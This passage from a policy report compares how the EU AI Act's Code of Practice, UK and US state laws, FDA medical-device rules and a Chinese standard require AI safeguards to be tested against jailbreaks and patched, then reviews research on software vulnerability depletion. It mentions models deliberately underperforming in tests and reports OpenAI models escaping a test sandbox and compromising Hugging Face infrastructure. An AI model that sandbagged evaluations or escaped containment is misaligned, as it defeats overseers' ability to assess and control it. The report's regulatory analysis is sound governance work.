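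The Code is voluntary and adds no obligations, but providers that do not sign it must still comply with Article 55. The European Commission expects them to explain how their own measures meet the law, for instance by comparing those measures with the Code's. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's security chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

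The chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has ten commitments, divided into measures, and four appendices. A signatory writes a framework for managing risk and applies it to each model. The signatory identifies the systemic risks, tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm could be, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds mitigations and repeats the process. The systemic risks always include these four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people.

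The signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model, justifying the decision to release it and describing the tests and mitigations. The Code calls safeguards "safety mitigations" and uses "security mitigations" for measures against theft, leaks and unauthorised access.

### How strong safeguards must be

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be appropriate, which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". It gives two examples, jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks (retraining the model to remove its refusals). The chapter does not name prompt injection.

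Signatories must also consider how they release the model. Refusal training that is strong enough for a model offered only through a website may be too weak for a downloadable one, which users can retrain. Signatories choose which safeguards to use, and the measure's suggestions include removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, and initially limiting access to vetted users.

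"Sufficiently" has no numerical definition. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators, and the drafters told stakeholders not to expect any in the final version. They strengthened the reporting commitments instead.

A signatory must work out what is sufficient from its own definition of acceptable risk. Under Measure 4.1, it defines measurable tiers for each of the four listed risks. It then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin in case attackers get around the safeguards. The tiers are based on what the model can do, so a signatory can comply without setting a maximum attack success rate.

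One argument for this flexibility is that a 2% success rate is harmless for a model with no dangerous knowledge but alarming for one that can guide a novice through making a weapon. However, two companies with equally capable models and equally weak safeguards could reach opposite decisions while both following the Code.

Several critics object to how much providers decide. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluations are hard to compare because their methods and reporting formats differ, and that it is hard to tell whether safeguards still work after deployment. In November 2026, civil society organisations, politicians and researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

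Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request, but the public may never see them. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that providers make important choices, such as when to stop testing, without having to disclose them as choices. Because of Measure 10.1, this is only partly true of signatories.

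### How signatories must test safeguards

Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test their safeguards against attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning. They must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented or disabled them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. The more the decision to release a model depends on a safeguard, the more thorough the test must be. For example, a filter needs intensive testing if the company relies on it to block dangerous help that its own tests show the model could give, but much less if the model lacks the dangerous knowledge.

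Appendix 3.2 requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the company's own risk scenarios. If one scenario involves a well-funded group that can retrain the model, testing it only by typing questions into a chat window is not enough. Testers must also give the model the tools and surrounding software it is likely to have in real products, and guard against it deliberately underperforming during tests. Because the company writes the scenarios, it influences how skilled the testers must be.

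Appendix 3.4 requires testers to have suitable expertise, enough computing power and adequate access. Where appropriate, access should include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Comparing that version with the public one shows how much difference the safeguards make. Testers must also have enough time, and the appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. This is not a fixed minimum, but developers cannot treat a weekend of testing as normal.

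Appendix 3.5 also requires the company to have independent external evaluators test the model. The evaluators must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and the company must not store or analyse their test data without permission. A company may go without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when it searched early and found nobody qualified, although it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the company has good reason to consider acceptable.

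To qualify for the second exception, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant capability benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also know of no other difference, including in the safeguards, that would materially increase the risk. Models already on the market when the Code was published can serve as reference models without having gone through the Code's full assessment, if the company knows enough about them and has no grounds to think their risks unacceptable.

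### Patching and the security of the developer's computers

Appendix 4.1 requires "regular software updates and patch management" to reduce the risk that someone exploits a vulnerability or runs malicious code, but it sets no deadline for installing a patch. It lists patching alongside multi-factor authentication and email filtering, all ordinary measures for protecting a company's network.

Commitment 6 of the Code sets out what Article 55's requirement of "adequate" cybersecurity means in practice. Each signatory must state which attackers its defences are meant to stop. At a minimum, these must include insiders and outside groups of about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and substantial hacking infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. A company must include hostile governments only if it expects them to attack. This threat model is still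 far more precise than anything in the Code about the people who might try to jailbreak a model.

To protect the weights, signatories must also register every device that stores them, encrypt them, limit who can access them and check training data for tampering. The Code also treats AI models as possible insider threats and requires sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to keep a model from copying itself out. This isolation can fail, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*).

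Appendix 4.5 adds checks on these defences, including security reviews by outsiders where internal expertise is inadequate, frequent red teaming, and bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws). These red teams try to break into the company's networks and buildings, whereas the testers in Appendix 3 examine how the model behaves under attack. A company could therefore pass its network and building tests and still release a model that is easy to jailbreak. Signatories may replace any listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective.

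Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it. But stolen weights also help an attacker find jailbreaks for that particular model, which may be running in thousands of products. A model can also become exempt after release, when someone publishes a more capable downloadable model. Article 55 contains no such exemption, so the Code in effect treats no special protection as adequate for these models. Exempt models must still meet Measure 5.1, which requires safeguards that withstand attack.

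### Keeping a released model resistant

Measure 1.2 of the Code requires signatories to assess a model's risks continuously and adjust their mitigations, but the Code contains no duty to patch the model. Signatories run lighter tests at points they have chosen in advance, such as after a certain time or when more users gain access. They also learn from serious incidents and monitor how people use the model. Suggested monitoring methods include bug bounties, user feedback and searches of public forums. If the results are worrying, signatories must widen the assessment or repeat it in full.

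Measure 7.6 links this work to the Model Report, which a signatory must update if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for the release has been materially undermined. The update requires a new full assessment. For its most capable models, a signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it counts as similarly safe or safer.

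If a newly public attack technique materially undermines a company's justification, the company must respond, even if its model has not changed and the first exception applies. This depends on the company noticing the attack and judging it important.

### A jailbreak found three months after release

Suppose a company releases a chatbot in March 2027. The company states in its Model Report that the model contains enough knowledge to help with a biological weapon, but that refusal training and a filter make the risk acceptable. In June a researcher reports a jailbreak that defeats both.

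| Stage | What the company must do | Part of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| The report arrives | Treat it as evidence from monitoring | Measure 3.5 |
| First checks | Widen the assessment or repeat it in full, depending on the results | Measure 1.2 |
| Comparison with the Model Report | Decide whether the jailbreak materially undermines the case for release | Measures 7.2 and 7.6 |
| Response | If the risk is unacceptable, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary and improve the safeguards | Measures 4.2 and 5.1 |
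| New tests | Attack the improved safeguards, with external evaluators unless an exception applies | Appendix 3 |
| Notification | Give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it internally | Measure 7.7 |
| Wider review | Reassess the whole framework if the jailbreak casts doubt on it | Measure 1.3 |

Measure 7.2 requires the company to list in its Model Report the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. If the list includes a jailbreak that defeats both safeguards, the company has to update the report. If the list is vague, the company can more easily argue that the jailbreak is too unreliable, or the answers too incomplete, to matter.

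The Code sets no deadline for the repair. The company must update the report "within a reasonable amount of time", and 20 business days of testing would push the update into July. A filter against the new attack could be running within days. Retraining may take longer, both for technical reasons and because the company may have to complete a full assessment first. The Code requires the company to finish that assessment before releasing a deliberate change to the model if the change triggers the update. Here the jailbreak triggered it, so the company could probably release a narrow repair first. But if the retraining also materially alters what the model can do, the company must finish the assessment before release. This protects users from a hasty repair that creates new problems, but it leaves the old weakness open for longer.

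The jailbreak may also affect the company's other models. If the company used the chatbot as the safe reference for a smaller model, and the chatbot no longer qualifies, the company has six months to find another reference or complete the assessments it skipped.

If a researcher discovers a jailbreak and harms nobody, the discovery is at most a near miss, which the Code does not require the company to report as a serious incident. The AI Office would learn of it mainly from the updated Model Report. If someone had used the jailbreak to cause harm, Measure 9.3 would require the company to submit an initial report within a set time of learning that the model was involved. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

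If the researcher had found an unpatched server instead of a jailbreak, the company's staff could install the patch under Appendix 4.1 and check that it worked. They would not normally need to reassess the model unless an intruder had already used the flaw to reach the weights.

### Who has signed, and whether the Code has changed

By September 2026, 21 organisations had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright in other ways. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, as Khayat, a French lawyer, notes. The Chinese developers Alibaba and Moonshot are also not on the European Commission's list of signatories.

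More companies have signed the Code than apply its security chapter, because a provider without a systemic-risk model can sign too. A signature also does not show how well a company carries out its commitments. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI published an account of how its practices line up with the Code, but this was the company's own description.

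The Commission had not announced a revised Code by early December 2026. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. In February 2026 the AI Office announced a taskforce of signatories to help them apply the Code consistently, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment on who within a company is responsible for risk. Similar guidance on Measure 5.1 could explain what "sufficiently robust" means without a revision of the Code.

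A stricter Code would not automatically bind the current signatories. The European Commission will invite them to sign any updated version, and they may withdraw their signatures at any time. A company that withdrew would still have to comply with Article 55 and show the Commission how it does so.

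## What do the United Kingdom, the United States and China ask for?

The United Kingdom has a short voluntary code that covers both testing and updating. The United States has no general federal duty to do either, though a federal law requires makers of connected medical devices to supply patches. Three states also require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and follow them. China sets numerical pass marks, but these mainly concern the content a model produces rather than its resistance to attack.

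### The British code and the European standard that followed

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. Its 13 principles range from staff training to the disposal of old models. "Shall" marks a requirement for companies that choose to follow the Code, and "should" marks a recommendation. Most provisions concern developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and system operators, who build it into their own business. When the government consulted on its plans in the summer of 2024, four in five respondents endorsed them, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

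Principle 9 requires developers to ensure that every model, application and system they release has been tested as part of a security assessment. Operators must test the system again before they deploy it, with the developer's support. The principle's other provisions are recommendations. Developers and operators should use independent testers with skills relevant to AI, and developers should share their findings with operators. Developers should also check whether a model's outputs would let someone reconstruct its hidden parts or its training data, or give users "unintended influence" over the system. The recommended check for unintended influence is the closest the principle comes to a test for jailbreaks.

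Principle 2 is firmer because it requires developers and operators to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks. But the UK Code does not set a maximum attack success rate, a minimum number of attacks or a minimum test length. A developer that ran a fixed list of old jailbreaks for an afternoon could arguably claim to have met the testing requirement.

Under Principle 11, as in ETSI's standard, developers shall supply updates and patches "where possible" and have contingency plans for when they cannot.

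The UK Code leaves "where possible" undefined. In the online shop described earlier, a patch is clearly possible for the SQL injection flaw but not for the assistant's tendency to follow strangers' instructions, so the developer has to rely on its contingency plan for the latter. Retraining is a harder case because it is technically possible, but a developer might argue that it costs too much for a small improvement, and the wording gives a customer little basis to object. The UK Code also accepts that AI systems will remain riskier than other systems whatever controls their owners apply.

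The UK Code also only recommends testing again after a major update, and it does not define "major". Under a stricter provision in Principle 7, developers and operators shall re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, so a firm that builds on another company's model cannot rely entirely on that company's tests. Operators shall also tell users before updating a model, and they should be able to restore an earlier working version, which helps if a repair makes the model worse.

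The British government wrote the code for a wider audience and submitted it to ETSI, which published it as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted it as a European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. The wording of the two principles hardly changed. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones, but this did not oblige companies to follow it.

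In the European version, ETSI also notes that a developer can be a provider under the AI Act, and that an operator can be a deployer, or a provider if it changes the system. This makes the standard easier to use alongside EU law, but following it creates no presumption of compliance unless the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal. Contracts may give the standard practical force, since ETSI has a separate specification for assessing whether a system conforms, and a buyer could demand such an assessment from a supplier.

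### Federal reports and federal tests in the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the largest American developers, those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, to tell the federal government the results of their adversarial tests and how they protected their models' weights. The order set no standard that the results had to meet. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the government has not replaced it with another compulsory reporting scheme for these tests.

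Federal testing returned in a different form in 2026. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June required officials to draw up a framework for assessing advanced models before their wider release. The framework is voluntary for developers, and the White House completed it by the deadline, weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies.

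These tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, whereas adversarial tests attack the model itself. A cyberattack test typically gives the model a practice target, such as a deliberately vulnerable network, and records how far it gets.

Tests of a model's hacking ability and tests of its resistance to attack can give completely different results. A model that cannot break into anything may still forward a user's private emails when a web page contains instructions to do so, and a model that is very good at hacking may be hard to jailbreak. The federal tests measure hacking ability, so taking part in them doesn't show whether a developer's product resists prompt injection. Their results still matter for deciding how strong the safeguards should be, because a jailbreak does more damage if the model is good at hacking.

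In early December 2026, Congress had several frontier AI bills pending but had passed none. Unless that changes, the general duties come from the states.

### State laws that hold developers to their own plans

California, New York and Illinois have adopted closely related laws for developers of frontier models, which all three define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. The laws place the heaviest duties on large developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

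The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company handles ten matters, including identifying dangerous capabilities, reducing the risks, using outsiders to assess whether its mitigations work, and protecting unreleased weights against theft and tampering.

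The law lets each developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards and decide how outsiders will test them. The developer also explains how it will decide when a model has changed enough to need a new public report. None of the three state laws requires adversarial testing by name or sets a deadline for fixing a weakness in a model.

California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. If a company promises that an outside red team will attack every new model for four weeks before release, then skips the test to beat a competitor, the state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million. A company that promises to use outside testers only "where appropriate" could skip the same test at little legal risk. The law therefore gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague, although journalists, customers and researchers can read the frameworks and compare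 them.

Large developers must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, summarising their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. A company may remove details to protect its cybersecurity, which is sensible for a weakness it has not yet repaired but makes the summary harder to check. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

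The laws concern catastrophic risks, such as expert help with a biological weapon or an AI system evading its developer's control. A risk counts only if a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Prompt injection that exposes one firm's emails falls far below that threshold. A jailbreak could qualify, but only if the jailbroken model could contribute to harm on that scale.

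The reporting rules are similarly narrow. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer need not report stolen weights on that ground if nobody has yet been harmed. A jailbreak that a researcher discovers without causing harm is not a critical safety incident either.

New York's law is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois's is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. They differ from California's mainly in timing, penalties and checks:

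| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds to believe it occurred | 72 hours after the developer has grounds to believe it occurred |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

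All three laws require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but only large developers face penalties for not reporting.

New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each matter, whereas California asks only how the company approaches it. That may make it easier for New York's attorney general to challenge a vague framework. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that a new state office will also be able to make rules. But Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that lawmakers cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to their present level. For a company that only just counts as large, a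 $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits in an AI law. The auditor must have access to technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, assesses the developer's internal controls and reports any material departures from the law's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

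The Illinois law does not require the auditor to attack the model, so an auditor could confirm that the company carried out the red teaming it promised without assessing how well it was done. The audit still addresses a weakness of the California approach, under which outsiders may struggle to discover that a company has broken its own framework.

Federal opposition may end these laws early. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DWT, reports that an executive order from President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The president's policy framework also calls for federal law to override state rules on AI development. DWT thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets. But an executive order cannot repeal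 a state law, so developers must comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

### The binding duty to patch medical devices

American law has a much firmer patching rule for some medical devices. In December 2022 Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that the section applies to companies seeking FDA permission to sell a "cyber device". It covers the main routes to market, including the 510(k) procedure, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

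The company must submit a plan for finding and dealing with post-sale vulnerabilities "in a reasonable time". The plan must include coordinated vulnerability disclosure, according to FDA Law Blog's *It's the Law Now* (2023). The company must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and supply a software bill of materials listing the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

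The law's official text on GovInfo requires manufacturers to address known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a "reasonably justified regular cycle". They must address critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible, without waiting for the next regular update. The law sets no deadline in days for either. But manufacturers must present their plan before they can sell the device, so the regulator can object while it still has the most influence. The UK Code has no such review before sale, and its phrase "where possible" leaves more room to do nothing.

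The section covers AI that meets its definition of a cyber device. According to FindLaw's copy of the statute, the device must include software that the manufacturer has validated, installed or authorised "as a device or in a device", and it must be able to connect to the internet. It must also have technical characteristics that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats, according to a summary by Blue Goat Cyber, a medical device security firm. A program that looks for tumours in X-rays can meet all three conditions even if the hospital installs it on an ordinary computer, because the software can itself be the device.

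Suppose such a program uses a faulty library to open image files. The software bill of materials helps the manufacturer discover that the product contains the faulty version, and the manufacturer can then patch it. Now suppose researchers find that small changes to an X-ray make the model miss a tumour. The law refers to cybersecurity vulnerabilities in general, so the manufacturer could not safely assume that it covers only coding errors. It requires updates and patches to "address" vulnerabilities, which could include mitigations such as retraining the model or screening the images. But retraining may also change the program's diagnoses on ordinary images, so the manufacturer would have to recheck the program's medical accuracy and consider whether the FDA must review the new version.

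Under the same definition, the section does not cover a general chatbot that answers health questions unless it legally counts as a medical device. It also does not cover a hospital assistant that only drafts appointment letters, even though a prompt injection could make it leak patients' addresses. A diagnostic device that cannot connect to the internet is also exempt.

### China's question banks and pass marks

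China has regulated public generative AI services through its Interim Measures since 2023. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes the draft security requirements as a supporting document that makes those regulations more specific. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued the final version, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (TC260-003), on 29 February 2024. According to the translation in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, providers could use it to assess their own services.

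The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, built on that document and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "GB/T" prefix means the standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but it supports the official registration and evaluation of services that can shape public opinion, so a provider that ignored it would probably have trouble getting approval. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organisations that helped draft it.

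The Chinese title uses the word *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security. CSET's May 2026 English translation mostly uses "safety" because the standard deals mainly with unintended problems rather than deliberate attacks. This affects how to read the numbers, because the standard's 31 risks include inciting the overthrow of the socialist system, promoting violence, age discrimination, revealing trade secrets and using someone's likeness without permission. For sensitive services such as medical information, the risks also include serious inaccuracy.

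The main pass mark requires at least 90% of a sample of the model's outputs to be free of all these risks. The standard defines model-generated content as what comes directly from the model, before any further processing, so the pass mark applies to the model without its output filter. The filter may catch some of the permitted failures before they reach the user.

An appendix suggests how providers should prepare for the assessment. It is "for reference", so its figures have less force than the 90% requirement in the main text.

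| Collection | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Minimum update interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 10,000 | 200 for each of 8 political and social risks, 100 for each of 9 kinds of discrimination | Weekly |
| Questions for testing generated content | 2,000 | 50 for each of those 17 risks, 20 for each of the other 14 | Monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the 17 risks | Monthly |
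| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 20 for each topic, such as Chinese history, gender and health | Monthly |

The last collection contains questions the model should answer, because a model could otherwise pass a refusal test by refusing everything. It includes questions about China's political system and beliefs, so a provider cannot block every sensitive subject. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a company that publishes compliance guides, the model must refuse at least 95% of 300 sampled questions that it should refuse, and at most 5% of 300 that it should answer.

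These samples are small enough that a model can pass by luck. A model that refuses 93% of dangerous questions in the long run would pass a random sample of 300 about one time in ten. The questions are meant to be difficult, since the standard defines a test bank as questions capable of causing risky outputs. But even a bank that changes every month is static, so it doesn't test how a model handles an attacker who revises each attempt in response to the last.

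Providers must also reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". In the suggested assessment, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. These checks offer little protection against data poisoning, because an attacker can use text that looks harmless and contains nothing on the list of risks.

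The provisions on deliberate attacks have no pass marks. Providers must continuously monitor user input to prevent injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks. They must regularly audit the code for vulnerabilities and check the model for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. If they find a backdoor, they can retrain the model or try to make it unlearn the behaviour. They must also deal promptly with problems that appear after release, and set up a process for reassessing the service after important updates.

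Separate rules cover models that run on a user's own device. The provider must have a way to update the model and must fix security vulnerabilities promptly, for example by sending out patches. If a user has not installed a major update for a long time, the provider must send several reminders. The standard does not require the provider to disable an outdated model, so a user who ignores the reminders can keep using the vulnerable version.

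CSET is unsure how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly. An inspector can easily verify that a provider updates its question bank every month, but would need considerable skill to judge whether the provider's monitoring can recognise a new kind of prompt injection.

### The rules compared

The table summarizes each EU rule in one line. Its numerical thresholds column covers only how well a system must perform in a test, not figures such as revenue limits and reporting deadlines.

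| Rule | Who is bound | Test duty | Update duty | Numerical threshold | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Code and ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers and operators of AI systems | Test before release and again before deployment | Updates "where possible", with contingency plans | None | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenues above $500 million | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Whatever the framework promises | None | Binding since January 2026 |
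| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | None | Binding from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly audit of compliance | As in California | None | Framework and audit binding from January 2028 |
| US section 524B | Manufacturers seeking to sell connected medical devices | No named test; processes must give reasonable assurance of security | Regular patches, and critical ones as soon as possible | None | Binding |
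| China GB/T 45654-2025 | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Content tests, monitoring for attacks, and reassessment after important updates | Prompt repairs, including patches for models on devices | At least 90% of sampled outputs free of listed risks | Recommended standard that supports binding regulations |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Test against thresholds the provider sets | Correct a system that no longer complies | None | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
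| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Adversarial testing | Continued mitigation of systemic risks | None | Binding since August 2025; the Code of Practice is voluntary |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | Regular security tests | Free security updates, usually for at least five years | None | Mostly binding from December 2027 |

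## Have patching duties made ordinary software safer?

A working patch removes one flaw, but a program may contain thousands. Researchers have debated for two decades whether patching makes a whole program harder to attack. The longest studies suggest that it does, slowly, in at least some projects. Publicity and deadlines seem to speed up repairs. There is much less evidence that a legal duty to patch reduces break-ins, and in 2025 organisations fell further behind in patching even the flaws that attackers were already using.

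### Does fixing flaws use them up?

In a 2004 workshop paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla asked whether real software has few enough vulnerabilities that fixing some leaves attackers with noticeably fewer to find. If a program contains 100 vulnerabilities and its developers fix 60, an attacker has 40 left to find. If it contains 100,000, fixing 60 changes almost nothing, and publishing those 60 helps anyone who attacks machines whose owners have not installed the patches.

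He imagined a researcher who discovers a flaw that nobody else knows about. If the researcher tells the vendor, the vendor publishes a patch, and attackers then use the flaw against everyone who is slow to install it. Call the cost of those break-ins C_pub. If the researcher stays silent, a criminal may find the same flaw and exploit it secretly, at a cost of C_priv, until somebody notices and the public phase begins anyway. With p as the probability of rediscovery, disclosure lowers the expected cost of break-ins only if

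p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret exploitation would add a quarter to the damage done in the public phase, for instance, the probability of rediscovery must exceed 80%. Rediscovery is that likely only if there are so few flaws that people are running out of new ones to find. Rescorla therefore looked for signs of this depletion, meaning that people find fewer flaws in a given release as it ages.

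He used the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a vulnerability database run by NIST. After cleaning the data, he had 1,391 flaws with an estimated date of introduction. He followed four operating system releases (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0) and, separately, the flaws introduced in each year from 1997 to 2000. None of the four releases had a reliable downward trend, and among the yearly groups, only the flaws from 1999 had a clear one.

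Rescorla then pooled all the flaws and got a half-life of roughly two and a half years, although pooling exaggerates depletion because a young program cannot yet contain old flaws. Even with that figure, his model suggested no net benefit from disclosure, because it gives later harm less weight than immediate harm. At a discount rate of 3% a year, secret exploitation would have to make a flaw at least 12% more harmful for disclosure to have a net benefit.

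FreeBSD 4.0 had only 39 recorded flaws, so failing to detect a decline does not show that the rate was constant. Rescorla acknowledged that the data were poor. He recommended moving some effort from finding flaws to installing patches faster, but excluded research into new types of flaw from his argument. He also thought a vendor might do better to fix flaws without announcing them, if attackers could not work out what the update had changed.

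Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* tested the claim in 2006 with better data. Rescorla had inferred when each flaw entered the code from the oldest version listed in ICAT, because ICAT did not record it. Ozment and Schechter read the source code instead. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security and publish every change, and traced 140 vulnerabilities through fifteen releases over seven and a half years.

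Of these flaws, 87 were already present in the first release studied. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, a statistically significant fall. Based on the best-fitting statistical model, people had found an estimated two-thirds or so of all the old flaws by the end of the period, and the expected rate of new reports had fallen from one every 20 days to one every 42 days.

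The number of old flaws fell slowly, since half of those eventually reported took more than two and a half years to surface. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had estimated a faster decline from a smaller data set, but Ozment later added a note telling readers to use the newer figures.

OpenBSD was a good test of Rescorla's pessimism, because if even its careful developers could not deplete the flaws in their code, less careful teams presumably could not either. But their success does not show that an ordinary vendor would achieve the same.

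Later studies disagree too. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years, added the Firefox browser, and concluded that both became less vulnerable. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found no decline in the rate of fixes in three other projects. *The Tip of the Iceberg* (Alexopoulos, Habib and colleagues, 2020) examined Debian, a large collection of open-source software, and found no clear evidence that fixing flaws lowers the rate at which people find new ones.

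| Study | Data | Did the rate fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Rescorla | Four operating system releases; 1,391 flaws grouped by year | Not reliably, except for flaws introduced in 1999 |
| Ozment and Schechter | OpenBSD, 1998–2005; 140 flaws | Yes, for flaws in old code |
| Neuhaus and Plattner | Mozilla, Apache httpd and Apache Tomcat; 379 reports | No |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Widely used packages in Debian | No clear evidence |
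| Shi and colleagues | OpenBSD, 1998–2020, 263 flaws; Firefox, 2011–2020, 1,630 flaws | Yes, in both |

One reason for the disagreement is that nobody measured how hard people were searching for flaws. If twice as many researchers examine a program, they may find as many flaws as before even though fewer remain. If researchers lose interest in an old release, the discovery rate falls even though the flaws are still there. Rescorla acknowledges this problem, as do Ozment and Schechter.

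The number of flaws found also depends on the search method. In *Security analysis is finally reaching software's long tail* (June 2026), a software engineer describes how a team at Google relied on fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. Over time the fuzzers found fewer flaws because the team had already found those that fuzzing could detect, but others remained deep in the program, where only a very precisely constructed input could reach them.

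New code also introduces flaws, which offset some of the repairs. Shi and colleagues found that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. In OpenBSD, the release with the most reported flaws per line of new code was one that had added encryption software. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that sustained repair can make old code safer over several years if developers leave that code largely alone.

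### Do publicity and deadlines speed up repairs?

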